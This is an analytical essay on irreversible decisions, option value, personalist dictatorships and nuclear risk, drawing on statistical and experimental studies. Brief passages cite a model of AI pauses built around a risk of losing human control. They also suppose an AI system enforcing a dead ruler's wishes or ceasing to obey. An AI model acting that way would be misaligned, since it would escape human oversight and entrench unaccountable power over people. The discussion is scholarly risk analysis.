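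A short time in office can have the same effect. A leader might bear the whole loss but care only about successes that come before they leave. If they have less than a 49 percent chance of still being in office when the results arrive, they too will prefer to act now. A secure ruler has less reason to hurry, which is an advantage, but that security may also protect them from the consequences of a mistake.

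Option value does not always change the decision. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 500, releasing now would be worth −410, which is reason enough to reject it without considering the value of waiting. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forests right. The theory is also less clear-cut when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back holds in more of these problems than economists had thought, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another.

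### Waiting has to teach something

The example assumes that a year of testing gives a perfect answer, which real tests rarely do. But even if the test caught only one in five bad technologies, with no false alarms, waiting would be worth 41, slightly more than releasing now.

Sometimes people can learn about a technology only by trying it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms adopting AI. In the model, a firm that runs a limited pilot learns things about its own operations that it could not learn by waiting, and it can still abandon the project. Pilots make sense for a dangerous technology only if the people running them can contain the damage. Even a small release of an organism that spreads by itself, for example, may amount to a full release.

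Waiting can also be dangerous if the hazard already exists. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent each year, independent from year to year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 percent, over thirty years and 63 percent over a century. The risk from an arsenal continues to accumulate if the arsenal outlasts the leader who built it.

This calculation depends heavily on whether the risk in one year is independent of the risk in the next. The average annual risk could be 1 percent because one leader in ten runs a 10 percent risk every year and the other nine run none. If one leader rules for the whole thirty years, the chance of catastrophe is then 9.6 percent. If a new leader takes over every year, it is 26 percent again, because the country takes a new chance each year on who is in charge. Long rule concentrates the danger in countries that get the dangerous leader,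 where the chance of catastrophe over thirty years is 96 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this to pausing AI development. He separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops the danger from training but not the danger from the model already in use, so it makes people safer overall only if safety researchers use the time well enough.

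In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of human control. He asks whether a lab could keep the monthly risk below roughly 1 percent while delaying by no more than a year. That would require halving the danger nearly six times, which takes about 17 months if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both limits. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, a plan that puts safety research first and then repeats the full-speed path can meet them, and it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A leader who promises to use a pause for safety work is therefore also taking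 a gamble, though usually a more reversible one than a release.

### Three ways a decision can become irreversible

Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in a trivial sense, since nobody can get the time back. The importance of irreversibility depends on how bad the change is and how hard it would be to undo.

Physical destruction is the clearest case. Survivors can rebuild a bombed city at great expense, but they cannot bring back the people who were killed.

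A technology that cannot be recalled once it spreads is different, because the release itself may hurt no one. Thomas Austin's rabbits and the published weights of an AI model are both examples. The owner gives up control over every later use. Once a founder publishes a model's weights, anybody with a copy can make a decision that one person used to control, so the unilateralist's curse applies. The yearly risk then continues even if the founder regrets the release.

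Political lock-in is a situation that later people cannot undo because someone has the power to stop them. It is especially worrying because it removes the usual way of correcting other mistakes, which is to replace the people in charge.

### Caplan's argument about lasting totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on this danger for Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and summarised the chapter for Econlib (2005). Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly all of their subjects' lives, have so far been fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao Zedong died. Caplan asks whether this pattern was inevitable or lucky.

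Caplan thinks a regime lasts if it can find successors who believe in it. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders see something of them or it will fall dangerously far behind, and what they see tends to weaken their belief. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries for future leaders to see.

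Successors may also be milder for another reason. One participant in an Econlib exchange suggests that dictators eliminate anyone as ruthless as themselves, leaving nobody like them to take over. North Korea may be an exception, since a father can train his son to be equally brutal, but another participant doubts that families are good at producing such heirs.

In Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the excuse for setting up a world government. This is a problem for proposals to control dangerous technologies through a single global authority, because one person could gain control of that authority.

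80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses Caplan's reasons, including better surveillance and longer-lived leaders, but puts the risk much lower than he does. A ruler who did not age would postpone the succession problem until they died by accident or assassination.

AI could also reduce a ruler's need for other people. Today a dictator relies on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to produce something to tax, and any of these groups can withhold its help. If machines did the work, the winning coalition might shrink to the ruler and the few people who maintain the machines. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI as capable as humans radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. An AI system might even keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the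 ruler's death, whether or not any human successor shared them. Remedies for AI-assisted seizures of power would have to work before rulers stopped needing other people, because afterwards there might be nobody able to apply them.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a regime would last. With a 1 percent chance of falling each year, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the yearly risk below 0.07 percent through every technical fault, internal feud and natural disaster. The ruler would also have to depend on the AI, and could lose power along with everyone else if it stopped obeying. If the AI always obeyed whoever held the passwords, a rival could take control by stealing them.

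A regime would first have to dominate the world or shut out its influence, which no government has done. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that a global totalitarian regime could outlast earlier ones because it would have no rivals. But it puts the chance of such a regime within a century or two at far below 50 percent, even if a world government already existed. Claims of longer lock-in have even weaker support. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its author's own case for societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy".

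But a regime could do permanent damage without lasting a thousand years. Fifty years would be long enough to start a nuclear war or release something that nobody could take back.

### When delay cannot be undone either

Option value favours whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, which can mean acting early rather than waiting. Sunstein gives the example of climate change. If a country waits, the warming may be irreversible, but if it acts, it cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions. Shifting from fossil fuels to nuclear power may also create irreversible risks. He concludes that the right decision depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

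Delay can lead to deaths. In the release example, waiting would be worth only 36 if it used up 60 percent of the gain, so the owner should release the technology now and accept the risk. A medicine that would save many people this year could easily be such a case. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, published by a site that campaigns for longer lives, imagines a world where everyone has a slow, fatal disease and one country has an evil dictator. Withholding the cure would ensure that the dictator eventually died, but everyone else would die too. This is a serious objection to using Caplan's worry about ageless rulers as a reason to block longevity research. The deaths are certain if nobody develops a cure, whereas permanent tyranny is speculative and there may be other ways to prevent it.

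A rival can also limit how long a decision-maker can wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leading AI developer can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. This result largely restates the model's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The model still shows why a leader might refuse a longer pause even if safety researchers could use the time.

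But the risk that a rival will release first does not always justify hurrying. Suppose a rival might release the same technology during the year's wait, with the same odds and the same effects on the world. The world would get 40 if the rival went ahead, the same as from releasing now, and 81 if the rival held back, so waiting would be at least as good as releasing now. The argument for hurrying depends on the rival's version being more dangerous, or on the rival using its lead to harm others. If the rival's release would be worth −60 to the world, waiting is better only if the chance of that release is below 29 percent.

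In a nuclear crisis, a president who waits for proof of an attack may lose land-based missiles before they can be launched, which is the argument for launch on warning. A president loses less by waiting if the country also has missiles on submarines that an attacker cannot find.

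## Statistical studies of personalist regimes

Theory does not settle whether a leader with personal control makes more dangerous decisions than a leader whom colleagues can stop. Political scientists have studied the question using the historical record since 1945, mostly by comparing how often different kinds of regime try to build nuclear weapons or start military conflicts. To do this, they first have to decide which regimes were personalist.

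### Measuring personalism

Geddes gathered information on authoritarian regimes by asking the same questions about each one. Way and Weeks combined the answers to eight of these questions into an index of the leader's personal power:

- Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favour?
- Do country specialists regard the politburo, or its equivalent, as a rubber stamp?
- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
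- If a party supports the regime, does the leader choose most of its top committee?
- Does the first leader's successor or heir apparent come from the same family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group?
- Has someone seriously disrupted the normal military hierarchy, or has the leader created new forces loyal to him personally?
- Has the regime murdered, imprisoned or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions, tribes, religions or ethnic groups?
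- If the leader comes from the military, do other officers have little say in most decisions?

For the years after 1999 they used an update by Joseph Wright, which classifies regimes but does not give the answers to individual questions.

None of the questions is about weapons programmes or wars, so the index does not simply define reckless regimes as personalist. But the answers still depend on judgement. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a politburo approves everything because it is terrified of the leader or because the leader consults its members beforehand and drops whatever they dislike. Specialists also answer with hindsight, and one who knows that a ruler started a disastrous war may be more willing to describe his colleagues as powerless. Nobody can be sure who will succeed the first leader until that leader has gone, so knowing who took over may affect how specialists code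 the years when the succession was still open.

Some important cases are disputed. Way and Weeks do not count Iran as personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, although many scholars would.

Later researchers built measures that can change from year to year under the same leader. Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner's measure uses facts such as how many offices the ruler holds, whether close relatives hold office, and how free the ruler is from party and military constraints. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's measure gives more weight to the ruler's control over the security forces. Both teams treat personalism as not directly observable and estimate it statistically from visible signs.

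These measures agree little with one another. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six measures of personalism, including some designed for other purposes, such as a count of veto players. Among autocracies, the correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. By comparison, the correlations between eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. All six measures of personalism broadly agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist, but they differ on China under Mao. Two studies of "personalist regimes" can therefore cover rather different sets of countries.

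The cut-off for calling a regime personalist also matters. Blattman and colleagues turn each scale into a yes-or-no label, sometimes by splitting it at the median. On the veto-player measure, about 75 percent of observations of autocracies score zero, and all of these count as personalist. Their definition covers rule by a small elite as well as by one person.

### Pursuing nuclear weapons

For a long time, most researchers thought that a country's form of government had little effect on whether it sought nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan's 2011 review of the field listed this as one of the few points on which researchers agreed. Democracy could plausibly discourage or encourage a weapons programme. Democracies might find it harder to hide one from opponents at home, but their politicians might be tempted to build a bomb because voters liked the idea, as many did in India and France.

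Way and Weeks thought earlier studies had made the wrong comparison. Most had compared democracies with all other countries, which grouped Saddam Hussein's Iraq with dictatorships whose leaders had to answer to a party or junta. If only personalist rulers are unusually keen on nuclear weapons, averaging them with other autocrats will hide much of the difference.

Way and Weeks compared personalist regimes with all other regimes from 1946 to 2009. Each observation covered one regime in one year, and a country left the data once it had acquired nuclear weapons. Because historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, they ran each analysis on two lists of dates, one by Sonali Singh and Way and the other by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. The figures below come from their January 2012 draft and may differ from the published ones. Their 2014 article has the same main finding,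 that personalist regimes are substantially more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons.

| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist regime-years with a programme | 7% | 5.4% |
| Other regime-years with a programme | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes, relative to others, in the basic model | 11 times | 25 times |
| The same odds in the most restrictive model | 5 times | 6 times |
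| Yearly chance of starting a programme, relative to others, in the basic model | 2.49 times | 2.39 times |
| Programme starts in the data | 17 | 15 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The basic model accounts for how many neighbours a country has and how long it has gone without a programme. The most restrictive model adds military resources and income per person, and leaves out countries whose economies are too small to make a programme likely.

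The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, the estimated odds fall from 25 times to about 6 times once the model includes income per person. Way and Weeks found that income itself had little to do with the fall. Income data were missing for the years after 2000, when North Korea was still pursuing the bomb, so adding income removed those years from the analysis. Since losing less than a decade of data can shrink the estimate this much, none of these ratios should be treated as a reliable measure of the effect of personalist rule.

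The margins of error are also wide. In the most restrictive model that uses Singh and Way's dates, the reported standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 20 for the odds ratio.

But the pattern held in most of Way and Weeks's tests. It held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, which rules out explanations based on permanent features such as geography. It also held when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, though they did not report leaving out several together. When they put other autocracies in a separate category, those regimes were statistically indistinguishable from democracies. This result is the most useful for the question of personal control because it suggests that the number of people who can stop the leader matters more than whether the country holds free elections.

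Foreign governments and inspectors have studied Iraq and Libya closely, so historians probably know more about early or half-hearted programmes there than in countries that aroused less suspicion. This may also bias both lists of dates.

### What to hold constant

Personalist regimes get into more military conflicts than other regimes, and countries in conflict have more reason to want nuclear weapons. Many researchers would therefore control for conflict, comparing only countries with similar levels of it. Way and Weeks argue that this is a mistake if personal rule caused the conflict.

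An example borrowed from labour economics shows why controlling for the consequences of personal rule can distort estimates of its effect. Education raises people's earnings partly by helping them get into better-paid occupations. A study that compares only people in the same occupation leaves out this benefit, so it misestimates education's total effect. Similarly, if a dictator picks fights and then wants a bomb because of the enemies he has made, both steps are consequences of personal rule. Controlling for the fights leaves out one of the ways personal rule leads to nuclear programmes. The resulting error can go in either direction, so adding more controls is not necessarily the cautious choice.

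Their main models therefore use the number of neighbouring countries as a rough measure of danger. A country with many neighbours has more potential enemies, and a dictator does not usually change that number.

Their argument is right if the aim is to estimate the total risk that personal rule creates, because that total includes deaths in war whichever step caused them. But conflict can also come before personal rule. A country facing a hostile neighbour may let one leader gather power, and may want nuclear weapons for the same reason. The hostility would then cause both, and the number of neighbours would be a poor measure of it, since some countries with many neighbours are safe.

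Way and Weeks therefore also tried three measures of long-running rivalry and one of involvement in military disputes. The association with personalism remained strong with all four. This makes it unlikely that an obvious foreign threat explains the whole association, although controls cannot show which came first when the threat and the leader's power grew together.

The statistics are weaker evidence of why personalist rulers seek the bomb, because the two reasons that Way and Weeks give, fear of being overthrown and the lack of opposition at home, would produce the same pattern. If fear is the main motive, invading one dictator may make others more determined to get nuclear weapons, as Way and Weeks warn. Promises not to invade would achieve less if the main reason is the lack of opposition.

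There is also some evidence that personalist rulers are more constrained than the theory suggests. Way and Weeks cite a finding by Abel Escribà-Folch and Wright that sanctions destabilise personalist dictators more than party or military rulers, perhaps because personalist dictators depend on foreign money to pay supporters. Way and Weeks reply that other rulers may risk sanctions only when their position is already strong, which would make sanctions look less effective against them.

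### Starting a programme and finishing one

Counting years of pursuit gives a lot of weight to slow programmes. By Singh and Way's dates, Muammar Gaddafi's Libya pursued nuclear weapons for 34 years and gave up in 2003 without getting any. Britain took five years to get them and France six, so Libya contributes about three times as many years of pursuit as the two combined.

Way and Weeks discuss research by Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, who argue that neo-patrimonial regimes, in which personal ties take the place of a professional state, are bad at finishing nuclear projects. Way and Weeks accept that personalist regimes may be inefficient, and expect the same distrust that ruins a dictator's army to slow his scientists. They therefore ran another test that counted only the starts of programmes, so that a long, failed programme had no more weight than a short, successful one.

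In this test, personalist regimes were between 2.39 and 3.20 times as likely as others to start a programme in a given year, depending on the model. The estimate of 2.49 had a p-value of 0.071, so a difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise about 7 percent of the time if there were no true difference. Only four of the eight models met the usual 5 percent standard. The results point in the same direction as the analysis of all programme years, but they are weaker.

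The statistical evidence is weak because it rests on only 15 to 17 programme starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that personalist regimes accounted for a fifth of all regime-years and six of 17 starts. They would then be 2.2 times as likely as other regimes to start a programme in a given year. If a historian reclassified one of those six starts as non-personalist, the ratio would fall to 1.7, and reclassifying one the other way would raise it to 2.8. Thousands of regime-years cannot make up for so few starts, because in most of those years a country only carried on with what it was already doing.

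Inefficiency also reduces the danger to everyone else, at least for a while. Even if personalist regimes start programmes 2.49 times as often as other regimes, they will end up with fewer arsenals if each programme is less than 40 percent as likely to succeed. But it would be unwise to rely on their incompetence. A personalist ruler can have a capable bureaucracy, as Stalin did, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Mao's China took nine years to build one. North Korea took 26 years by Singh and Way's dates, but it succeeded. India took 24 years, so slow progress is not peculiar to dictators.

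### Starting conflicts

Most governments have never had a nuclear weapon, so conflicts between states provide more evidence about how leaders use the force available to them. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) compares how often different kinds of autocracy start international military conflicts. Research of this kind usually counts militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so most are far less serious than a war.

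Weeks found that autocracies differ widely in how often they start conflicts. Civilian regimes whose elites can hold the leader to account start no more conflicts overall than democracies do. She expects personalist rulers to start more, partly because they face little restraint and partly because people who are ready to use force are more likely to become such rulers. She also expects military juntas to be more warlike than civilian regimes, because the officers who can restrain a junta's leader are less sceptical of force than civilian officials.

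Her point about juntas shows why counting the people involved in a decision is not enough. An officer corps can include a dozen people who are able to stop the leader, but if most of them think force works, giving them a vote could make war more likely.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having done so, makes countries more likely to start disputes. Personalism may explain some of the disagreement, because latent states with personalist rulers appear more likely to start disputes than other latent states. The proposed reason is that the prospect of a future bomb makes attacking the country look riskier, which emboldens a ruler who already has few people to restrain him. If so, a nuclear programme may become dangerous years before it produces a weapon.

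### The leader or the regime

Many leaders of personalist regimes fought their way to power, and a person who has survived a coup or a civil war may be more comfortable with danger than someone who spent thirty years rising through a party. If this selection effect explains the statistical pattern, removing the people who can block an ordinary politician's decisions would not make that politician reckless.

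Fuhrmann (2015) describes a study he did with Michael Horowitz, which found that former rebels, meaning leaders who had taken part in a rebellion against a state, were especially likely to pursue nuclear weapons once in office. They suggest that such leaders care a great deal about national independence and have little faith in allies to protect them. Ukraine gave Russia the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Fuhrmann thinks it would have been much less likely to do so under a former rebel, though it still might have. He says that rebel experience is only one of several factors that policymakers should consider.

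This explanation differs from a taste for risk. A former rebel might want nuclear weapons because he distrusts promises of help, and he might be right to distrust them. The explanation also overlaps with personalism, because rebels who win power can often design the new regime around themselves. Studies of former rebels and studies of personalist regimes may therefore each pick up some of the effect the other is meant to measure.

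*Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014), by Jeff Colgan and Weeks, starts from the well-established finding that countries are especially likely to get into military conflicts after a revolution. Earlier research attributed this partly to the aggressive leaders whom revolutions bring to power. Colgan and Weeks add that revolutions often lead to personalist dictatorships, so the same revolution may both bring an aggressive leader to power and remove the institutions that could have restrained him.

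Other scholars disagree about how revolutions affect institutions. Blattman and colleagues cite research finding that revolutionary regimes are more institutionalised and more stable than other autocracies, and further work finding that the effect depends on the coalition that made the revolution. A revolutionary party whose members fought together for years may be strong enough to control its leader, as the Soviet party eventually did with Khrushchev.

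The most informative comparison would be between similar leaders with and without people who could stop them. If former rebels sought nuclear weapons equally often in both situations, a better consent rule would achieve little, and keeping risk-takers out of office would matter more. The available data contain too few nuclear programmes to make that comparison well. The way dictators come to power is another reason not to apply the findings to presidents or company founders, who rarely win their positions in a civil war.

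### Economic growth

There is far more data on economic growth, since almost every country has a growth rate every year. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, Blattman and colleagues report raw average growth of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year would make a country about 64 percent richer after fifty years.

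Blattman and colleagues then used a more demanding test, which compares a country's income across changes of regime while accounting for worldwide conditions and the economic trouble that often precedes a change. The estimates below show the difference in GDP per person between personalist and institutionalised autocracies in the first year. Power consolidation is Gandhi and Sumner's measure, and it appears twice because they paired it with two definitions of autocracy.

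| Measure of personalism | Estimated difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation, first definition of autocracy | −0.99% | Yes |
| Power consolidation, second definition of autocracy | −1.10% | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' regime categories | −0.64% | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' year-by-year index | +0.12% | No |
| Executive constraints | +0.06% | No |
| Presidentialism | +0.23% | No |
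| Veto players | −0.86% | Yes |

The penalty is significant in three of the seven comparisons, and two of those use the same measure of personalism. Blattman and colleagues claim only that whenever autocracies do worse than democracies in these tests, the personalist ones account for it. With other sources of income data, Geddes and colleagues' categories usually show a significant penalty too, but the presidentialism measure sometimes shows a significant advantage for personalist regimes. Personal rule is probably bad for growth on average, but the result depends on who classifies the regimes.

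The causes are also uncertain. By the power-consolidation measure, personalist regimes have less private investment, perhaps because investors fear that an unchecked ruler will seize what they build. By the veto-player measure, they have lower school enrolment and higher child mortality, which fits the theory that a ruler with a small winning coalition spends less on public goods. Blattman and colleagues also find some evidence that conflict contributes to the penalty.

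Growth rates vary much more among autocracies than among democracies, but they vary widely in institutionalised autocracies as well as in those ruled by one person. The raw data therefore do not show that one-person rule causes the wider spread of very good and very bad results.

Growth data can show whether unchecked rulers tend to make worse decisions about matters that come up every year, but they are much less informative about the chance of a catastrophe. A ruler may neglect schools because his supporters send their children abroad, yet be very careful about nuclear war because it would kill him too. Another may manage the economy well for twenty years and then risk everything on an invasion. A country can also recover from a fall in income, and a regression on average income gives no special weight to an event that would destroy the country.

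### No nuclear wars to count

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, when the United States, a democracy, bombed Japan, which had none. Statistical studies therefore cannot directly estimate how much personal control changes the chance of nuclear war.

The absence of such a war is some evidence that the risk has not been extremely high, but it is very weak evidence about personalist rulers in particular. Nuclear-armed countries accumulated about 380 country-years between 1946 and the end of 2009, by Singh and Way's dates. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 0.8 percent in each country-year, independently of the others, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of no war. The Soviet Union under Stalin, China under Mao and North Korea together account for only about 22 of those country-years. For them, a yearly risk as high as 13 percent would leave the same 5 percent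 chance of no war.

Those 22 years are therefore compatible with personalist rulers being far more dangerous than others, no more dangerous, or safer. The evidence on nuclear programmes and smaller conflicts gives some reason to suspect they are more dangerous, because rulers who seek the bomb more often and start more disputes have more opportunities to end up in a nuclear crisis. In such a crisis, however, leaders who threaten readily might still back down when their own survival is at stake, and there have been too few such crises for regime statistics to show whether they do.

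## Experiments and natural experiments on leaders and groups

Historical statistics cannot easily separate the effect of a leader's character from the effect of having nobody to stop the leader. Experimenters can separate the two by making some people feel powerful and not others, or by giving the same decision to individuals and to groups. Chance occasionally provides a similar test, as when a ruler dies of a heart attack and somebody else takes over. This evidence can help show whether power changes how a person judges risk, and whether groups judge it better than individuals. But nobody can run an experiment with a real nuclear crisis, so most of the evidence comes from students, companies and national economies.

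### Why biases might matter more in an unchecked leader

McDermott argues that four biases are especially dangerous in personalist leaders: overconfidence, the planning fallacy, the illusion of validity and the prominence effect.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own projects. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who she says expected the war in Ukraine to be over in three days. In experiments, people do not make this mistake about other people's projects. When the project is their own, they focus on the plan instead of how long similar tasks took in the past. This is a reason to want a second opinion from someone who did not make the plan, even someone no cleverer than the leader.

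The illusion of validity is people's tendency to overestimate how well they can predict something when the information fits a coherent story. In an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, people thought that a nuclear war following a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war in general. This can't be true, because any nuclear war that follows such a conflict is also a nuclear war in general.

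The prominence effect comes from the need to justify a choice. People give priority to the value that is easiest to defend, usually their own side's security, and neglect others, such as the lives of people abroad.

Psychologists have good experimental evidence for these biases in ordinary people. McDermott infers that the biases have more influence over personalist leaders, who choose advisers for loyalty and don't have to persuade a governing coalition. That is plausible, but none of the experiments she cites compares dictators with leaders whom colleagues can stop. Her argument is also weaker for the prominence effect. A prime minister who has to defend a war in parliament needs a justification more than a dictator does, and so may be more tempted to appeal to security, although McDermott notes that people also justify their choices to themselves.

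Experiments give better support to the idea that having to persuade someone improves judgement, but the effect depends on the audience. In their review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that instead. Advisers who want to please a leader are in the same position, so the leader may learn little even from a lot of advice.

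Elected leaders can avoid unwelcome advice too. McDermott describes how President Jimmy Carter grew frustrated with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who opposed the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Vance had a right to be heard but could not veto the mission, and Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance was out of town or unavailable.

### Overconfidence among officials and players

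Judging uncertainty is part of national security officials' job, but those tested by Friedman (2025) in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were overconfident. The study tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, making 63,130 judgements in total. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only about 57 percent of the time. About 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement.

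They also judged low probabilities badly. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance of being true were true 32 percent of the time. A leader with equally poor judgement who was willing to accept at most a 10 percent risk of disaster might therefore take gambles that ended in disaster about a third of the time, because they misjudged the risk rather than because they had a high tolerance for it.

Friedman found that the officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the survey given to one of the groups of officials. This suggests that government experience does not cure overconfidence, though two minutes of training significantly reduced it. But the survey measured quick intuitions, and the officials had less reason to be careful than they would when making a real decision. Friedman also describes an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit,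 which found that the forecasts were systematically underconfident. Careful analysis may therefore correct much of the overconfidence, if leaders wait for the analysis and read it.

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by McDermott, Dominic Johnson and colleagues, tested whether overconfidence leads to aggression. People played the leaders of imaginary countries in conflict, after predicting how they would rank among 200 players. Those who made unprovoked attacks had predicted a rank of 60 on average, and those who avoided war had predicted 75. The true average rank is about 100, so even the peaceful players were overconfident. The most confident players also tended to get the worst results.

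The experimenters measured confidence but did not assign it at random, so something else, such as competitiveness, could have made the same players both confident and aggressive. Men were more overconfident and attacked more often than women, but the experimenters could not separate the effect of testosterone from other differences between the sexes. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (2025), a large randomised trial in men, found no detectable effect of testosterone on risk aversion or seven other economic preferences. A single dose may not have the same effect as a lifetime of high testosterone, but these studies give little basis for judging leaders by their hormones.

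Overconfidence may also help a leader to win. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated competition between states that overestimated their strength, underestimated it or judged it correctly. The overconfident states came to dominate because they attacked more often, collected more resources and took on fights that cautious states wrongly avoided. This could explain why so many leaders are overconfident, even if their overconfidence is bad for everyone else. The result is much less reassuring about nuclear war, because overconfidence helps only if the winners can keep their gains and the losses are not so great that nobody benefits.

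### Feeling powerful

In the five studies of *Power, optimism, and risk-taking*, Anderson and Galinsky (2006) tested whether power itself makes people more willing to take risks. They measured participants' general sense of power or used a task to make them feel powerful. People who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and made riskier choices. For example, they were more willing to have unprotected sex and to reveal their interests in a negotiation. Revealing one's interests can help both sides reach a better deal, so not all of the extra risk-taking was foolish.

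Power seemed to increase risk-taking by making people more optimistic about the risk, not by making them more confident in their own abilities. If the same is true of leaders, power puts everyone in more danger mainly by distorting the leader's estimates of risk. The effect was weaker when powerful people felt responsible for others, so a president who thinks constantly about the public's safety might be less affected than a student who feels powerful for ten minutes. A ruler who feels responsible to nobody might be more affected.

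A press release published by Newswise extended the findings to heads of state and chief executives, although the participants were students. Twenty years of absolute rule could have a larger or smaller effect than a few minutes of feeling powerful in a laboratory.

An earlier, closely related experiment with 42 people found that holding an expansive posture made them feel more powerful and take more risks. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) tested this with 200 people in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*. Participants felt more powerful but took no more financial risk. The study tested posture and did not repeat Anderson and Galinsky's studies, but it is a good reason to doubt that any small boost to a person's sense of power makes them reckless.

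How secure people's power is may affect their risk-taking, as well as how much power they have. In later experiments, Galinsky and colleagues found that people with power they might lose took more risks than people whose power was secure. People with no power and no prospect of gaining any also took more risks. This fits the idea of gambling for resurrection, and suggests that a dictator who fears a coup could be more dangerous than a secure one. But that dictator would be taking risks because of the threat of removal, not because of unlimited power.

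### Whether groups judge risk better

James Stoner (1961) found that groups took more risk than individuals, although early experimenters had expected groups to be more cautious. For *A Comparison of Individual and Group Decisions Involving Risk*, his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he gave management students a series of dilemmas in which an imaginary person could choose a safe option or a more attractive but risky one, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. He measured their risk tolerance by asking for the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option. Groups that discussed the dilemmas and reached agreement accepted lower chances of success than their members had accepted alone, an effect psychologists called the risky shift.

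Later researchers found that groups became more cautious on some dilemmas. Myers and Lamm (1976), in *The Group Polarization Phenomenon*, reviewed the evidence that, more generally, discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already favoured on average. Members hear more arguments for the popular side, and they may want to appear at least as committed to it as everyone else. Discussion could therefore make a cautious board more cautious and an enthusiastic board keener, so the protection a board provides depends, as with majority voting, on whom the leader appoints.

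Groups do better in experiments with money. Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, asked individuals and small groups how much they would pay for lotteries. The average group was more risk-averse than the average individual when the chance of winning was low, but less risk-averse when it was high. Risk preferences also varied less among groups than among individuals. So a group may be less likely than an individual to have an extreme tolerance for risk, even when groups are no more cautious on average.

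*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that can lead to war: dismissing an offer because an adversary made it, assuming that an adversary's harmful acts are deliberate, and gambling to avoid a certain loss. Groups had these biases just as strongly as individuals. It made no significant difference whether one member had the final say or everyone decided together, and diverse groups were about as biased as similar ones.

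Kertzer applied the findings to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022). He suggested that Putin might take bigger military risks because the invasion was going worse than expected, and that group deliberation would probably not have reduced this tendency.

This is strong evidence that talking things over is not enough to remove a bias, but giving each member a veto could still reduce the risk. Suppose a shared bias raises each person's chance of approving a dangerous act from 20 to 30 percent, but they otherwise judge independently. Five people who all had to agree would then approve it about 0.24 percent of the time. That is about eight times as often as without the bias, but far less often than the 30 percent for one person deciding alone. Real groups would lose much of this advantage if their members copied one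 another or relied on the same faulty evidence.

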